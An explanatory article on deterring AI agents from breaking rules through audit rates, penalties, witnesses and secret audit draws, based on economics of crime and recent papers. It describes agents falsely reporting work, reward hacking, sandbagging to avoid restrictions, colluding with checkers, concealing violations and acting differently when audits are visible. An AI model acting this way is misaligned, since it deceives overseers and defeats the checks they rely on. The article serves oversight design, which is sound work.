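# Deterring Strategic Deviation in Populations of AI Agents: Audits, Witnesses and Tests before Deployment

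## What it means to deter AI agents from breaking the rules

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as writing and running code, managing an inbox or placing orders. Companies have begun to run many agents side by side in environments where they share tools and pass work to one another. An agent can sometimes achieve more of its goals by breaking the rules of its environment than by following them. Deterrence means arranging checks and consequences in advance so that breaking the rules would leave the agent no better off. Tax authorities, employers and police forces have long faced versions of this problem, and economists had studied it for decades before AI agents came into use.

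Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that review software and run its tests, and gives each agent credit for every review it reports as done. Running the tests uses time and computing budget, but reporting that they passed takes one line, so an agent whose goal is to collect credit can collect more by reporting reviews it never did. The company won't repeat every review, so it has to decide how many to check, how carefully, and what to do with an agent whose report turns out to be false.

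### Deviation, error and collusion

An agent commits a *strategic deviation* when it breaks a rule because doing so serves its goal, given what it believes. For example, it might skip a review and report it as done because that earns more credit. An agent that runs the wrong tests by mistake and reports a pass also files a false report, but its deviation isn't strategic. The company's logs may show the same line of text in both cases, but the two kinds of agent respond differently to changes in the penalty. If the company doubles the penalty for false reports, agents that deviate strategically have a reason to stop, while confused agents will mostly carry on as before and need better tools or training.

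The distinction is less clear in practice. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper that applies economic theory to AI agents, cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that coding agents often game their tasks without any explicit plan to deceive in their written reasoning. An investigator who searches the reasoning for such a plan will miss those cases.

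Collusion is a separate problem. Suppose one agent reviews the software and a second agent checks the review. A reviewer that files an empty report on its own risks being caught by the checker. If the two agents pass each other's empty reports, that risk disappears, and a penalty large enough to deter either one alone may never be applied. This can happen without a conspiracy. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite independent pricing algorithms that settled on prices above the competitive level, both in laboratory games and in real markets. One proposed explanation is that the algorithms explored too few alternatives while learning and got stuck.

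### Why the company cannot simply watch

Economists call the company's position a *principal-agent problem*. A principal delegates work to an agent that knows things the principal does not and may have different goals. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) that systems of language-model agents fit this description, whether the principal is a person or a supervising model. They use the standard term *agency loss* for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and the one it gets.

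The company lacks two kinds of information. It cannot see whether an agent ran the tests, a problem called hidden action or moral hazard. It also cannot tell in advance which of its 1,000 agents would skip them given the chance, a problem called hidden information or adverse selection. Rauba and colleagues give reasons to expect both problems to last. Each agent works from its own context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take in at once, and a supervisor does not automatically share that context. Nobody can read an agent's intentions from its numerical parameters, and its explanation for a decision may not match the computation that produced the decision. The company could collect every log and intermediate step, but if reading them took longer than doing the task, there would be little point in delegating.

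One way to deal with hidden action is to reward results. Rauba and colleagues use the example of a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. The miner will shirk on a fixed wage but work hard for a bonus that depends on finding gold. The software company could likewise withhold credit until a module has run for six months without a fault. But that would be slow, and a module can run well by luck, so checking a sample of the work is still attractive.

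### Rules that hold when everyone follows them

A *mechanism* is the set of rules a designer commits to about what to check, who checks it, and what follows from the result. In the review case, an *audit* is a check of one reported review, and the *audit rate*, p, is the probability that a given report is audited. Audits miss some false reports, and the *detection probability*, d, is the chance that an audit of a false report exposes it. A *witness* is another agent or system that observes or re-checks an action and reports on it, such as a second model that reruns the tests or a program that records which commands the first agent issued. The quality of the witnesses largely determines d.

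The designer's commitment to auditing matters because the agents choose whether to comply before the audits happen. Once all 1,000 agents comply, every audit finds no violations and looks like wasted money. A designer who is free to cancel the audits will be tempted to, and agents that foresee this have less reason to comply. Economists study this temptation in a model called the inspection game.

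An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when following the rules is each agent's best choice, given that the others follow them. Both definitions consider only one agent changing its behaviour at a time, so they don't rule out collusion. A bad equilibrium may also exist alongside the good one. For example, if agents audit each other and only an honest audit can expose a lazy auditor, a population in which everyone skips both reviews and audits can also be stable. Bergemann and colleagues require only that good conduct be *an* equilibrium, not the only one, and they leave mechanisms that would prevent collusion to future work.

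They are stricter about incentive compatibility, which must cover honesty and obedience together because an agent in their framework first reports something about itself and then acts. If the two were treated separately, an agent could gain by combining two violations that would not benefit it individually. For example, it might falsely claim that it cannot run a certain kind of test, get an exemption from showing test output, and then skip the review altogether.

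### The deterrence condition

The calculation needs two more quantities. The *gain*, g, is what an undetected deviation is worth to the agent, compared with following the rule. The *penalty*, F, is what the agent loses when an audit exposes it, beyond forfeiting the gain. A false report escapes with probability 1 − pd and brings in g. With probability pd an audit exposes it, and the agent ends up worse off by F. On average, then, the deviation is worth

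(1 − pd) × g − pd × F

and it does not pay when this comes to zero or less. Collecting the terms in pd gives the deterrence condition:

pd ≥ g / (g + F)

Suppose a false report brings the agent a gain of 10 if it goes undetected and a penalty of 90 if it is exposed, and an audit exposes it 80% of the time. The right-hand side is 10/100, or 0.1, so p must be at least 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which means the company has to audit at least one review in eight. At an audit rate of 10%, the agent still gains 2 on average from a false report (0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90). At 15%, it loses 2 on average. At exactly 12.5% the agent is indifferent, so the designer should set the rate higher than that.

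Deterrence depends only on the product of p and d, so audits that expose fewer false reports must be more frequent. If an audit exposes 40% of false reports instead of 80%, the company must check a quarter of the reviews. If it exposes fewer than 10%, agents still gain from false reporting even when the company audits every review.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime, which Gary Becker founded in 1968. According to Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, Jeremy Bentham gave deterrence a sophisticated treatment as early as 1789, but economists then mostly ignored the subject until Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of the 1968 article, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more utility from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Becker's offender keeps the proceeds and, with some probability, pays a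 fine. Replacing the fine with g + F and that probability with pd gives the condition above, provided the offender cares only about the average outcome.

That proviso matters because two mechanisms with the same expected penalty can deter an agent differently. Becker showed that an offender who likes risk responds more to a rise in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its severity, and that the opposite is true of an offender who dislikes risk.

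The agent's beliefs also matter, because it is deterred by the audit rate it thinks it faces. Suppose the company audits 25% of long reviews and no short ones, half the reviews are short, and the agents can tell which kind they have. The average audit rate is still 12.5%, but agents can fake every short review without risking an audit. Bergemann and colleagues account for this in their definition, which requires obedience to be the best choice after every signal an agent might receive, not just on average across signals.

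### What an AI agent can lose

A fine has little effect on a program that owns nothing, so the penalty F has to take another form. The mildest is lost task credit, where the company cancels credit for an agent's other reviews along with the false one. During training, the credit is a numerical reward, and behaviour that earns a low reward becomes less likely. Bergemann and colleagues point out that such rewards are free and have no upper limit, unlike any fine on a person.

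The company can withdraw a working agent's access to tools or to the whole environment. A blacklist extends the exclusion to other environments, but Hadfield and Koh note that agents may be able to erase or falsify their records, and that the identity and registration systems that make blacklists effective against people and firms do not yet exist for AI agents. A designer could also require a deposit that the agent forfeits if it is caught breaking the rules. This requires the agent to have something of value. The closest legal arrangement Hadfield and Koh discuss is a form of legal personhood in which an agent holds assets in its own name that a court can seize.

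Their alternative is to make a registered person or firm answerable for whatever the agent does. This would probably require new law, because courts seldom hold anyone liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control, and users are giving agents ever vaguer instructions. Liability would work indirectly, by giving the operator a reason to set p, d and F properly. A fine on the operator counts towards F only if the agent's goals include its operator's finances.

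The same caution applies to every penalty on this list, since F depends on how much the penalty sets back the agent's own goals. For example, an agent whose only goal is to finish its current task loses nothing from a ban that starts after the task ends.

Raising the penalty F costs little and lets a designer save money by auditing less often. With a penalty of 990 instead of 90, auditing one review in 80 would satisfy the condition. Becker's analysis supports combining very high penalties with rare audits when offenders care only about averages. Polinsky and Shavell give three reasons against this. Offenders have limited wealth to lose, and heavy fines place an extra burden on people who dislike risk. Also, if a small offence already carries the maximum penalty, nothing discourages a larger one. For example, an agent that faces removal for skipping one test faces no further penalty for falsifying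 the log too.

Mistaken penalties harm innocent agents and, as Polinsky and Shavell explain, also weaken deterrence, because they shrink the difference between what a violator and a rule-follower can expect. In the review case, if 5% of audits of honest work end in a wrongful penalty of 90, the required audit rate rises from 12.5% to about 13.2%, and six or seven honest agents in every 1,000 receive the penalty each round. The mechanism's *overhead* includes these wrongful penalties, together with the computing, delay, money and human attention that audits and witnesses use up.

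### Do language-model agents weigh gains against penalties?

This arithmetic predicts behaviour only if language-model agents act as though they weigh possible gains against possible losses.

One argument that AI agents have preferences starts from how developers train them. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, and on what Bergemann and colleagues call the literal view, an agent's preferences are whatever training has reinforced. Preferences can also serve as shorthand for stable choices, without assuming that a model wants anything. Some data support that use. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT's choices in allocation problems often passed standard tests of consistency. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that as models grew larger, their choices between pairs of options became more transitive (a model that ranked A above B and B above C more often ranked A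 above C). Bergemann and colleagues also cite tests that bear more directly on penalties, in which models deliberately scored lower after learning that a high score would bring restrictions.

Rauba and colleagues defend the assumption that agents are rational against the objection that real decision-makers are not. They say that economists use rationality as a deliberate simplification even for people, and that it fits systems built to optimise an objective better than it fits people. Becker similarly said that his theory can apply to criminals even if they lack perfect knowledge and cannot calculate very quickly.

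Training can produce this pattern even in agents that never weigh the consequences. When developers retrain or remove agents whose misconduct they detect, the misconduct they miss survives. After enough rounds, the remaining agents misbehave mainly where oversight is weak, as calculating agents would. Penalties can therefore work on agents that never think about them, but they also select for violations that audits fail to catch, so a detection probability measured today may be too high later.

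Hadfield and Koh doubt that economists can apply their models of people to AI agents unchanged. They cite work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that disputes whether language models have stable preferences at all. An earlier draft of their chapter lists more of the evidence, including a test of strategic reasoning on which the best model of 2024 did only 33% better than guessing. That model is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to current ones. A more durable objection is that nobody knows what a given model is optimising. In one experiment they describe, a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which no estimate of g and F for the coding task would have predicted.

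Measured preferences also depend on the prompt, as Bergemann and colleagues concede. The gain and the penalty therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model, and the same model may have one threshold when its operator asks for as much credit as possible and another when the operator asks for careful work. Among 1,000 human reviewers, some would cheat at an audit rate of 5% and fewer at 10%, so an employer who cut back on audits would get some warning, but a thousand copies of one model with the same prompt might all start cheating at about the same audit rate. Hadfield and Koh raise a similar concern about errors, which do not average out when the same agent is used everywhere, and it seems to apply to deviation too.

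On balance, these arguments support the direction of the deterrence condition better than its exact threshold. Either consistent choice or selection in training would be enough to make agents deviate less when pd or F rises. The claim that deviation stops at an audit rate of 12.5% is much stronger, because it depends on the agent's own values for the gain, the penalty, the audit rate and the attitude to risk, which the designer can only estimate.

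### Kinds of evidence

Theory gives exact answers, but only for agents that behave as the theory assumes. Simulation can handle populations too complicated to solve on paper, such as those in which agents imitate one another or audits share a limited budget. However, the modeller still chooses the payoffs, and a striking result may come from that choice. Researchers test whether language-model agents behave as the theory assumes by varying the audit rate or the penalty and counting violations. The weakness of these experiments is realism, since an agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

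The record of a real incident shows what agents did when nobody had staged the situation, but it is a single case with no comparison group, and several explanations may fit it equally well. In red-teaming, people or AI attackers try to make the actual system fail. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attackers did not think of the right approach. Neither result measures how often ordinary agents would deviate when no one is attacking.

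## How often to audit: what the theory says

The deterrence condition gives the lowest audit rate that makes honesty the better choice, but it leaves out the auditor's incentives. The inspection game includes them by treating the inspector and the inspected party as players who each choose what to do and cannot commit in advance.

### When the auditor cannot commit

Consider again the company whose 1,000 agents review software. An audit costs the company 1 and exposes a false report 80% of the time. Exposing a false report is worth 20 to the company, because the company can then redo the review before faulty software ships. As before, the agent gains 10 from an undetected false report and loses 90 from an exposed one.

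The company and the agents cannot settle into a pattern where each always does the same thing. If every agent complies, audits waste money, so the company stops auditing. Every agent then gains by filing false reports. Each audit would now bring the company 15 on average (0.8 × 20 − 1), so it audits everything, and an agent that files a false report loses 70 on average. The agents go back to complying, and the cycle repeats.

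The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which some agents deviate and the company audits some reports. Each side's rate has to leave the other side indifferent, since otherwise the other side would change what it does. Write x for the share of reports that are false, c for the cost of an audit and V for the value of a catch. An audit brings in x × d × V on average, so the company is indifferent when

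x = c / (d × V) = 1 / (0.8 × 20) = 6.25%

The agents are indifferent when the deterrence condition holds exactly:

p = g / (d × (g + F)) = 10 / (0.8 × 100) = 12.5%

In a round of 1,000 reports, about 62 are false. The company audits 125 reports and exposes about six of the false ones. Those catches are worth about 125 in total, which is what the audits cost.

The penalty F appears in the second formula, for the audit rate, but not in the first, for the violation rate. If the company doubles the penalty to 180, the audit rate falls to about 6.6% (10 / (0.8 × 190)) and violations stay at 6.25%. The heavier penalty deters agents at first. But as violations fall, audits catch too few to cover their cost, and the company cuts them until deviation is worthwhile again. At the new equilibrium it audits about 66 reports a round and exposes about three violations. The money it saves on audits equals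 the value of the catches it loses.

The company has to change its own payoffs to reduce violations. Halving the cost of an audit halves the violation rate to about 3.1%, and so does doubling the value of catching a violation. Detection quality affects both the violation rate and the audit rate. If audits exposed only 40% of false reports, violations would settle at 12.5% and the company would audit a quarter of the reports.

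An AI system that learns to audit from rewards is in much the same position as this company. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a pair of models that learn together: a solver that answers questions, and an auditor that decides whether to send an answer for a more expensive check. They assume that ordinary training gives the solver something extra for a persuasive wrong answer. The solver keeps that gain even when an audit exposes it, and audits never miss. The auditor earns a reward for each catch, pays for each audit, and pays a further charge whenever it audits an answer that turns out to be sound. The equilibrium has the same form as before:

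share of bad answers = (audit cost + false-alarm charge) / (catch reward + false-alarm charge)

audit rate = gain from a bad answer / loss when an audit exposes it

The first formula again does not include the solver's penalty. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a stronger penalty deters the solver but also weakens the auditor's reason to audit.

With an audit cost of 1, a catch reward of 20 and no false-alarm charge, 5% of answers are bad at equilibrium. A false-alarm charge of 5 raises that to 24%. A designer might well add such a charge to protect honest agents without realising that it also discourages the auditor from checking answers.

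The solver and the auditor may not reach this equilibrium. Developers train models in small steps, and two models that keep adjusting to each other can circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. Agarwal and colleagues find that, in general, the models do not converge to it. Honest answers with constant auditing are stable only if the auditor loses nothing by auditing, and honest answers with no auditing are stable only if the solver gains nothing from a bad answer.

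Their remedy is a third program, a controller that keeps changing the rewards as the two models adapt. The designer gives the controller a score for each outcome. In a toy version, a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone scores 1, a wrong answer that the auditor catches scores 0.5, a refusal to answer scores 0.1, a false alarm scores −0.3 and a missed error scores −1. The controller tries different reward schemes and favours those that score well, aiming to keep the two models near honest answers and few audits.

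In a test on programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this cut hallucinated solutions by 52% compared with the best alternative tested. On a separate benchmark, the reduction was 32% compared with a fixed reward. These results are decent evidence that moving rewards can help during training. They are weaker evidence about deployed agents, whose parameters no longer change between audits, and about strategic deviation, since a model can produce a wrong program without having anything to gain from it.

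### Publishing a rate and keeping to it

Suppose the company instead publicly commits to auditing 13% of reports. An agent that files a false report now loses 0.4 on average, so all 1,000 agents comply. The company pays 130 a round for audits that find no false reports.

Commitment cuts the company's losses by about nine-tenths, even though it looks wasteful on its own. Assume that a false report does 20 worth of damage unless an audit exposes it, so catching one is worth 20. Without commitment, 62.5 false reports a round would do 1,250 worth of damage, and the catches would only just cover the cost of the audits.

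Commitment also makes heavier penalties useful again. With a penalty of 180, the company can announce an audit rate of 7% and pay 70 a round instead of 130, and every agent still complies. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a general version of this result. If the penalty rises, a committed principal can lower its audit rate in proportion, which keeps each agent's expected penalty the same and saves money on audits. A heavier penalty therefore never leaves a committed principal worse off, at least in a model where audits never accuse the innocent.

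An auditor can still be tempted to skip audits after announcing a rate. One safeguard is to take the decision away from anyone who might be tempted, for instance by having a simple program draw the sample at a fixed rate and an outsider count the audits. This protects p but not d, because an auditor can meet its quota and still skim each report. While every agent is honest, a careless audit produces the same result as a thorough one.

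### Different rates for different claims

A single audit rate is wasteful when some false claims are worth more than others. Das and colleagues let the principal set a separate rate for each kind of claim. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people whose countable assets are below $2,000. The agency cannot verify every applicant's assets, so it must choose which declared amounts to check and how often. In the model, each agent has a true type and reports a type, which may be false. The agent receives a payment that depends on the report and incurs a penalty if an audit shows the report to be false. Audits always detect false reports, so d is 1.

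The software company could use the same approach. Suppose it has 900 agents. A third do light reviews for a credit of 1, a third do standard reviews for 5, and a third do deep reviews for 10. An agent that exaggerates its work loses 100 if the company audits it. Nobody gains by claiming a light review, so the company doesn't need to audit those claims. An agent that did a light review gains 4 by claiming a standard one, so the company needs to audit just over 4% of standard claims to cancel that gain. The same agent would gain 9 by claiming a deep review, so the rate for deep claims needs to be just over 9%. If the agents are honest, the company audits about 12 standard claims and 27 deep ones. Auditing all claims at 9% would take 81 audits.

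In general, the principal picks a value u and sets the rates so that no false claim is worth more than u on average:

audit rate for a claim = (payment for the claim − u) / penalty for the claim

Agents whose honest payment is above u then tell the truth, and those whose honest payment is below u make whichever false claim pays best. Lowering u requires more audits but leaves fewer liars. Das and colleagues use this threshold to narrow the search for good audit rates to a short list, whose length grows with the square of the number of types. The best policy on the list may leave some agents lying if the audits needed to stop them would cost more than their lies do.

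Their principal counts penalties as income, as a government does with fines, but a company that withdraws an agent's access collects nothing. The method also works when the objective is total welfare. Payments and penalties then cancel out, leaving only the value of the work and the cost of the audits.

Bergemann and colleagues require only that good conduct be one of the possible equilibria. Das and colleagues assume that when the audit rates allow several equilibria, the agents reach the one that is worst for the principal. In one of their examples, half the agents are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and a false claim to the higher payment costs the agent 4 if the principal audits it. If the principal audits less than 25% of the higher claims, every agent entitled to 1 lies. If it audits more than 25%, every agent tells the truth. At exactly 25%, the agents entitled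 to 1 do equally well by lying or telling the truth. The principal's payoff is then 1.875 if they all tell the truth and 0.25 if they all lie, so it should audit slightly more than 25%. No rate is exactly optimal, since any rate above 25% could be slightly lower, but the principal can get as close to a payoff of 1.875 as it likes.

Guarding against the worst case takes so little extra auditing because the agents have nothing to coordinate. Once the principal fixes its audit rates, each agent's payoff depends only on its own report. This would not hold if agents audited one another, so the result does not rule out collusion between a reviewer and its checker.

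In an *adaptive* audit, a company waits for the reports before deciding how many to check. It might, for example, check more deep claims when it sees unusually many of them. Das and colleagues prove that adaptive audits add nothing if penalties grow no faster, in proportion, than payments do. Any penalty that is a multiple of the payment plus a flat fee meets this condition. For example, a driver who evades a road toll in Virginia pays the toll plus an administrative fee of up to $100.

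The proof assumes a *continuum* of agents, a population so large that no single agent can change the overall pattern of reports. Whatever pattern emerges under an adaptive policy, each agent faces one particular set of audit rates, which the company could have published at the start. An adaptive policy can also use threats to rule out bad equilibria, such as auditing everyone if the reports look wrong. Under the condition on penalties, slightly higher fixed rates also rule out these equilibria.

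The theorem does not cover agents that act as a bloc. A thousand copies of one model with the same prompt are not a continuum in this sense, because if they all respond alike, one copy's report changes only when all the others change too, and that shifts the overall pattern of reports. A hard cap on audits causes a related problem even for independent agents. 39 audits are enough while all 900 agents are honest, but if they all claimed deep reviews, 39 audits would check only about 4% of the claims and agents would gain by lying.

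### Audits repeated over time

Most companies audit round after round, and both sides learn as they go. The company may not know at first how many agents would have reason to exaggerate, and the mix may change from month to month. For this case, Das and colleagues give a learning procedure that tries different sets of rates and gradually favours those that have worked well. Its total payoff may fall short of what the best fixed rates, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. The guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per round shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so it is a tenth as large after a hundred times as many rounds.

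The guarantee assumes that agents respond only to the audit rates in the current round. But a firm that operates agents in the company's environment for years has reason to look further ahead. It could have its agents behave well for a few months so that the company learns to audit them less, and then exploit the low rates. The procedure of Das and colleagues offers no protection against this strategy.

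On the other hand, a firm that expects to stay in the environment for years has more to lose. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) applies its results on repeated monitoring to an AI agent that chooses in each period whether to follow a protocol or deviate for profit. The principal sees noisy signals, such as logs, test results and human reviews, and decides whether to let the agent keep its access. The penalty is the value of the lost access, which may be large for such a firm.

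The principal also has to decide how much evidence to collect before acting. In the paper's example, one type of deviation produces a warning signal 40% of the time and another about 73% of the time, and the principal restricts the agent if any signal in a block is a warning. A block of three signals catches the first type about 78% of the time and the second about 98%. Longer blocks catch more deviations but delay the penalty, and a delayed penalty is less of a deterrent to an agent that cares less about later losses. If the agent values each period at 90% of the one before, the expected penalty for the first type of deviation, discounted for the delay, is 36% of the value of the lost access with a one-signal block, 57% with three signals and only 35% with ten. If honest work sometimes sets off the same warning, longer blocks also restrict more honest agents.

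Repetition can also help the company keep to its published audit rate. If the agents' operators can count the audits, they will notice when the company falls short, and false reports the next month may cost it more than it saved by skipping audits.

### Agents that hide what they did

So far the detection probability has been fixed, but an agent that can conceal a violation has some control over it. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden study such agents in an October 2026 working paper, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* Market Business News reports that in their model, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect the agent. The agent can take an authorised or an unauthorised route, and can put effort into making the unauthorised one harder to detect. More frequent audits deter some violations but give the agents that still commit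 violations a stronger reason to hide them.

The review case shows how this could mislead a company. Suppose hiding a false report lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and cuts the chance that an audit exposes the report from 80% to 20%. Half the agents gain 10 from an undetected false report, and the other half gain 3. The penalty is 90 for all agents.

At an audit rate of 1%, hiding isn't worth the effort, and all the agents file false reports openly. The company then raises the rate to 12.5%. The agents with little to gain now comply, because a false report would lose them money whether they hid it or not. The others start hiding their false reports and still gain 6.5 each on average. So the audits have deterred half the violations, but the other half are now much harder to find. A rate of 12.5% would have been on the threshold for deterring these agents if they could not hide anything, but because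 they can, it would take 45%.

The company's records would make false reports look much rarer than they are. Before the change, 80% of its audits exposed a false report. Afterwards only 10% do, because half the reports are false and an audit exposes a false report only 20% of the time. If the company still believes that an audit exposes a false report 80% of the time, it will conclude that 12.5% of reports are false (10% divided by 80%) instead of 50%.

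Gans and Holden also identify conditions under which infrequent random audits deter every type of agent in their model. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to conceal it. The agent must not learn before it acts whether an audit is coming. And the provider must be able to build strong enough penalties into the agent's objective.

The first and third conditions depend on each other. In the review case, a hidden violation still leaves evidence that an audit finds 20% of the time. If the company raises the penalty from 90 to 990, it can deter all the agents by auditing just over 4.5% of reports. But if hiding destroyed all the evidence, a false report would bring the high-gain agents 9 whatever the audit rate or penalty. A more credible check also gives agents a stronger incentive to tamper with any records they can reach, according to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026),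 which fits a model to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face.

Gans and Holden suggest making violations less rewarding and harder to conceal, and giving agents credit for stopping or for disclosing a problem. They illustrate the last idea with a task that an agent cannot complete legitimately. If the agent earns credit only for completion, and can lose no more than that credit, it has nothing to lose by cheating. In the deterrence condition F is then zero, so pd would have to be 1, which means auditing everything and catching every violation. If completion instead earns 10 and an honest report that the task is impossible earns 9, an agent that cheats risks losing 9 to gain 1 more, and a pd of just over 0.1 is enough to deter it.

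Such a credit could lead an agent to report that a hard task is impossible just to avoid the work. The company would then need to audit those reports too.

Market Business News stresses that Gans and Holden predict these effects from assumptions about the agent and do not measure them in deployed systems.

### Keeping the draw secret

Committing to an audit rate works best when the rate is public. But the random choice of which actions to audit has to stay secret until the agent has acted. An agent that knows which actions will be audited can limit its deviations to the others. Its deviations are then never audited, so no penalty will deter it, whatever the published rate.

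A leaked draw also spoils the company's measurements. Companies use random audits to estimate how often agents break the rules, and the estimate is sound only if agents behave the same way whether or not an audit is coming. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, state the exact condition: nothing the agent can observe before it acts may carry information about whether this action will be audited. When the condition fails, the estimate is too low by

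(1 − audit rate) × (violation rate when unaudited − violation rate when audited)

The company observes only the audited actions, so its estimate settles at the violation rate among those. The true overall rate is a weighted average of the violation rates among audited and unaudited actions, with a weight of 1 minus the audit rate on the unaudited ones.

Zhu and colleagues measured the gap between the true violation rate and the rate in audited cases, using an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini that could see whether an audit was coming. The agent attempted a violation in 22.1% of unaudited cases and 14.6% of audited ones. At an audit rate of 20%, the true rate was therefore 20.6%, and an estimate from the audits alone would have been 6 percentage points too low. In a simulation of the extreme case, an artificial agent that always knew whether it would be audited attempted violations in 79.2% of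 cases, and the audits found none.

Raising the audit rate reduces the error in the estimate, but at low audit rates the statistical margin around the estimate shrinks faster, so the company becomes more confident in a number that is still wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested an upper bound on the true rate for unaudited actions that should have held at least 95% of the time. In runs that reused the measured data, the bound held less than 1% of the time when the agent could see which actions were drawn for audit, and 99% of the time when the same audits were invisible to it.

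The GPT-4.1 mini agent was following an instruction that Zhu and colleagues had planted in its input, which told it to attempt the violation unless it saw an audit. They did not establish that a model would do this without being told to. The formula holds whatever the agent's motive, but the size of the gap comes from a single model under one kind of attack.

A company can often meet the condition by drawing the sample after the agent has acted. In the review case, it can wait until an agent has filed its report before deciding whether to check the report. This does not work for actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a message to a customer, because the audit has to come before the action.

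### Setting the theorems against real agents

Unlike an experiment, a theorem covers every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents that nobody has built yet. Theorems are also good at exposing self-defeating plans. A company could keep raising penalties while its auditors inspected less and less, and the inspection game explains why violations would not fall. The company can learn this without knowing g or F precisely, as long as it knows that its auditors respond to the chance of catching a violation.

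An equilibrium rate is less reliable as a forecast. A rate of 6.25% could mean that about 62 in every 1,000 agents deviate. But if the agents are copies of one model and respond alike, the company might see almost no false reports for several rounds and then many at once. The average might still be close to 6.25%, but the company would learn little about the next burst from auditing the quiet rounds.

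Data on real agents give the theory some support. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) compares a deterrence model with the behaviour of AI agents on research tasks, some of which cheated to raise their scores. The model predicts that agents under a greater threat of detection will cheat for smaller rewards, and the data point in that direction. However, the group of agents still cheating changed at the same time, so the data do not show how strongly any given agent responds. For example, among agents that hide their false reports, raising the audit rate from 1% to 12.5% raises the average gain of those that still cheat from 6.5 to 10. Each agent's gain stays the same, but the average rises because agents with little to gain stop cheating.

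The same paper points out that auditing an agent by rerunning its work on fresh data will expose a cheat whose advantage disappears on that data, but won't deter one whose advantage carries over. This matters for every formula above, because a single figure for d can hide the difference. Audits that catch 80% of violations might catch four kinds out of five every time and never catch the fifth. An agent that can choose will pick the fifth kind, so d is zero for that agent.

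Concealment is also less predictable in real models than in the theory. In Gans and Holden's model, an agent decides whether to cheat and whether to hide it by the same calculation, so an agent that cheats will also hide it whenever hiding benefits the agent. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which tested language models on coding tasks, found that cheating and hiding vary separately from one model to another. The agents could not alter their logs, so they hid their cheating in how they reported their work. A company that knows how often a model cheats therefore still has to measure how often it hides the cheating, and has to measure this again when it changes models.

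## How many witnesses to use, and how to make them report truthfully

A company can raise the detection probability, d, by having several witnesses check each audited action. Suppose k witnesses rerun the tests behind an audited review, and each has a chance q of spotting a false report. If they succeed or fail independently of one another, they all miss it with probability (1 − q)^k, so

d = 1 − (1 − q)^k

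If each witness detects 70% of false reports (q = 0.7), two together detect 91%, three 97.3% and four 99.2%. A company that wants 99% detection needs four witnesses. Whether the fourth is worth adding depends on how often the company audits, since more frequent audits can make up for weaker ones.

The formula assumes that witnesses are honest, don't all miss the same things, and do the checking. A designer can't safely assume any of this.

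### Corrupt witnesses and checkable evidence

Suppose 20% of the available witnesses are corrupt and will vouch for any false report, while the honest ones spot every false report. The company picks three witnesses at random. If it acts on the evidence of a single honest witness, the check fails only when all three are corrupt, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If it goes by majority vote, the check fails when at least two are corrupt, which happens 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). Even with nine witnesses, a majority vote fails about 2% of the time, more often than three witnesses do under the first rule.

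The gap widens when honest witnesses make mistakes. If each honest witness spots a false report only 70% of the time, the check fails 8.5% of the time when one witness is enough and 41% of the time when a majority has to agree.

The company can let one witness decide only if it can check that witness's evidence. Otherwise a corrupt witness could lie and get an honest agent penalised. A random panel of three has a 49% chance of including at least one corrupt witness. The company can check a report of a failing test by rerunning the test, but it can't check a witness's opinion that a review looks careless in this way.

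*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) applies this principle to find faulty or dishonest machines in a network that no single party controls. Each machine keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Each entry has a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes all the later fingerprints. The machine also signs its latest fingerprint and sends it with each message. If it later rewrites its log, or shows different logs to different people, the fingerprints it signed are evidence of the change or mismatch, so the log is called *tamper-evident*.

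Each machine has a set of other machines as witnesses. The witnesses collect the fingerprints it has signed, download its log and confirm that the two match. Then they start a correct copy of the machine's software, feed it the inputs in the log, and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. If the outputs differ, a witness publishes the relevant part of the log with the machine's signature, and anyone can repeat the check without trusting the witness. If the machine does not provide its log, the witnesses pass their unanswered request to other machines, which treat it as a suspect until it responds.

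PeerReview needs only one honest witness for each machine. If 1,000 agents had three witnesses each and 20% of witnesses were corrupt, about eight agents would have only corrupt witnesses. With eight witnesses each, the chance of any agent having only corrupt witnesses would be below 1%. A million agents would need 12 witnesses each to stay below 1%, so the number of witnesses needed per agent grows slowly with the population.

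Message traffic grows faster than k, the number of witnesses per machine. Every witness downloads the machine's log, which creates traffic proportional to k. Each witness also searches the log for fingerprints signed by other machines and forwards them to all of those machines' witnesses, in case the audited machine was hiding them for an accomplice. This forwarding traffic grows with k², so going from three witnesses to eight multiplies it by about seven.

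Replay also works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so a different answer on a rerun doesn't prove that an agent broke a rule. Witnesses can still replay the predictable parts of the work to check, for example, whether the agent ran the test command and what the tests returned.

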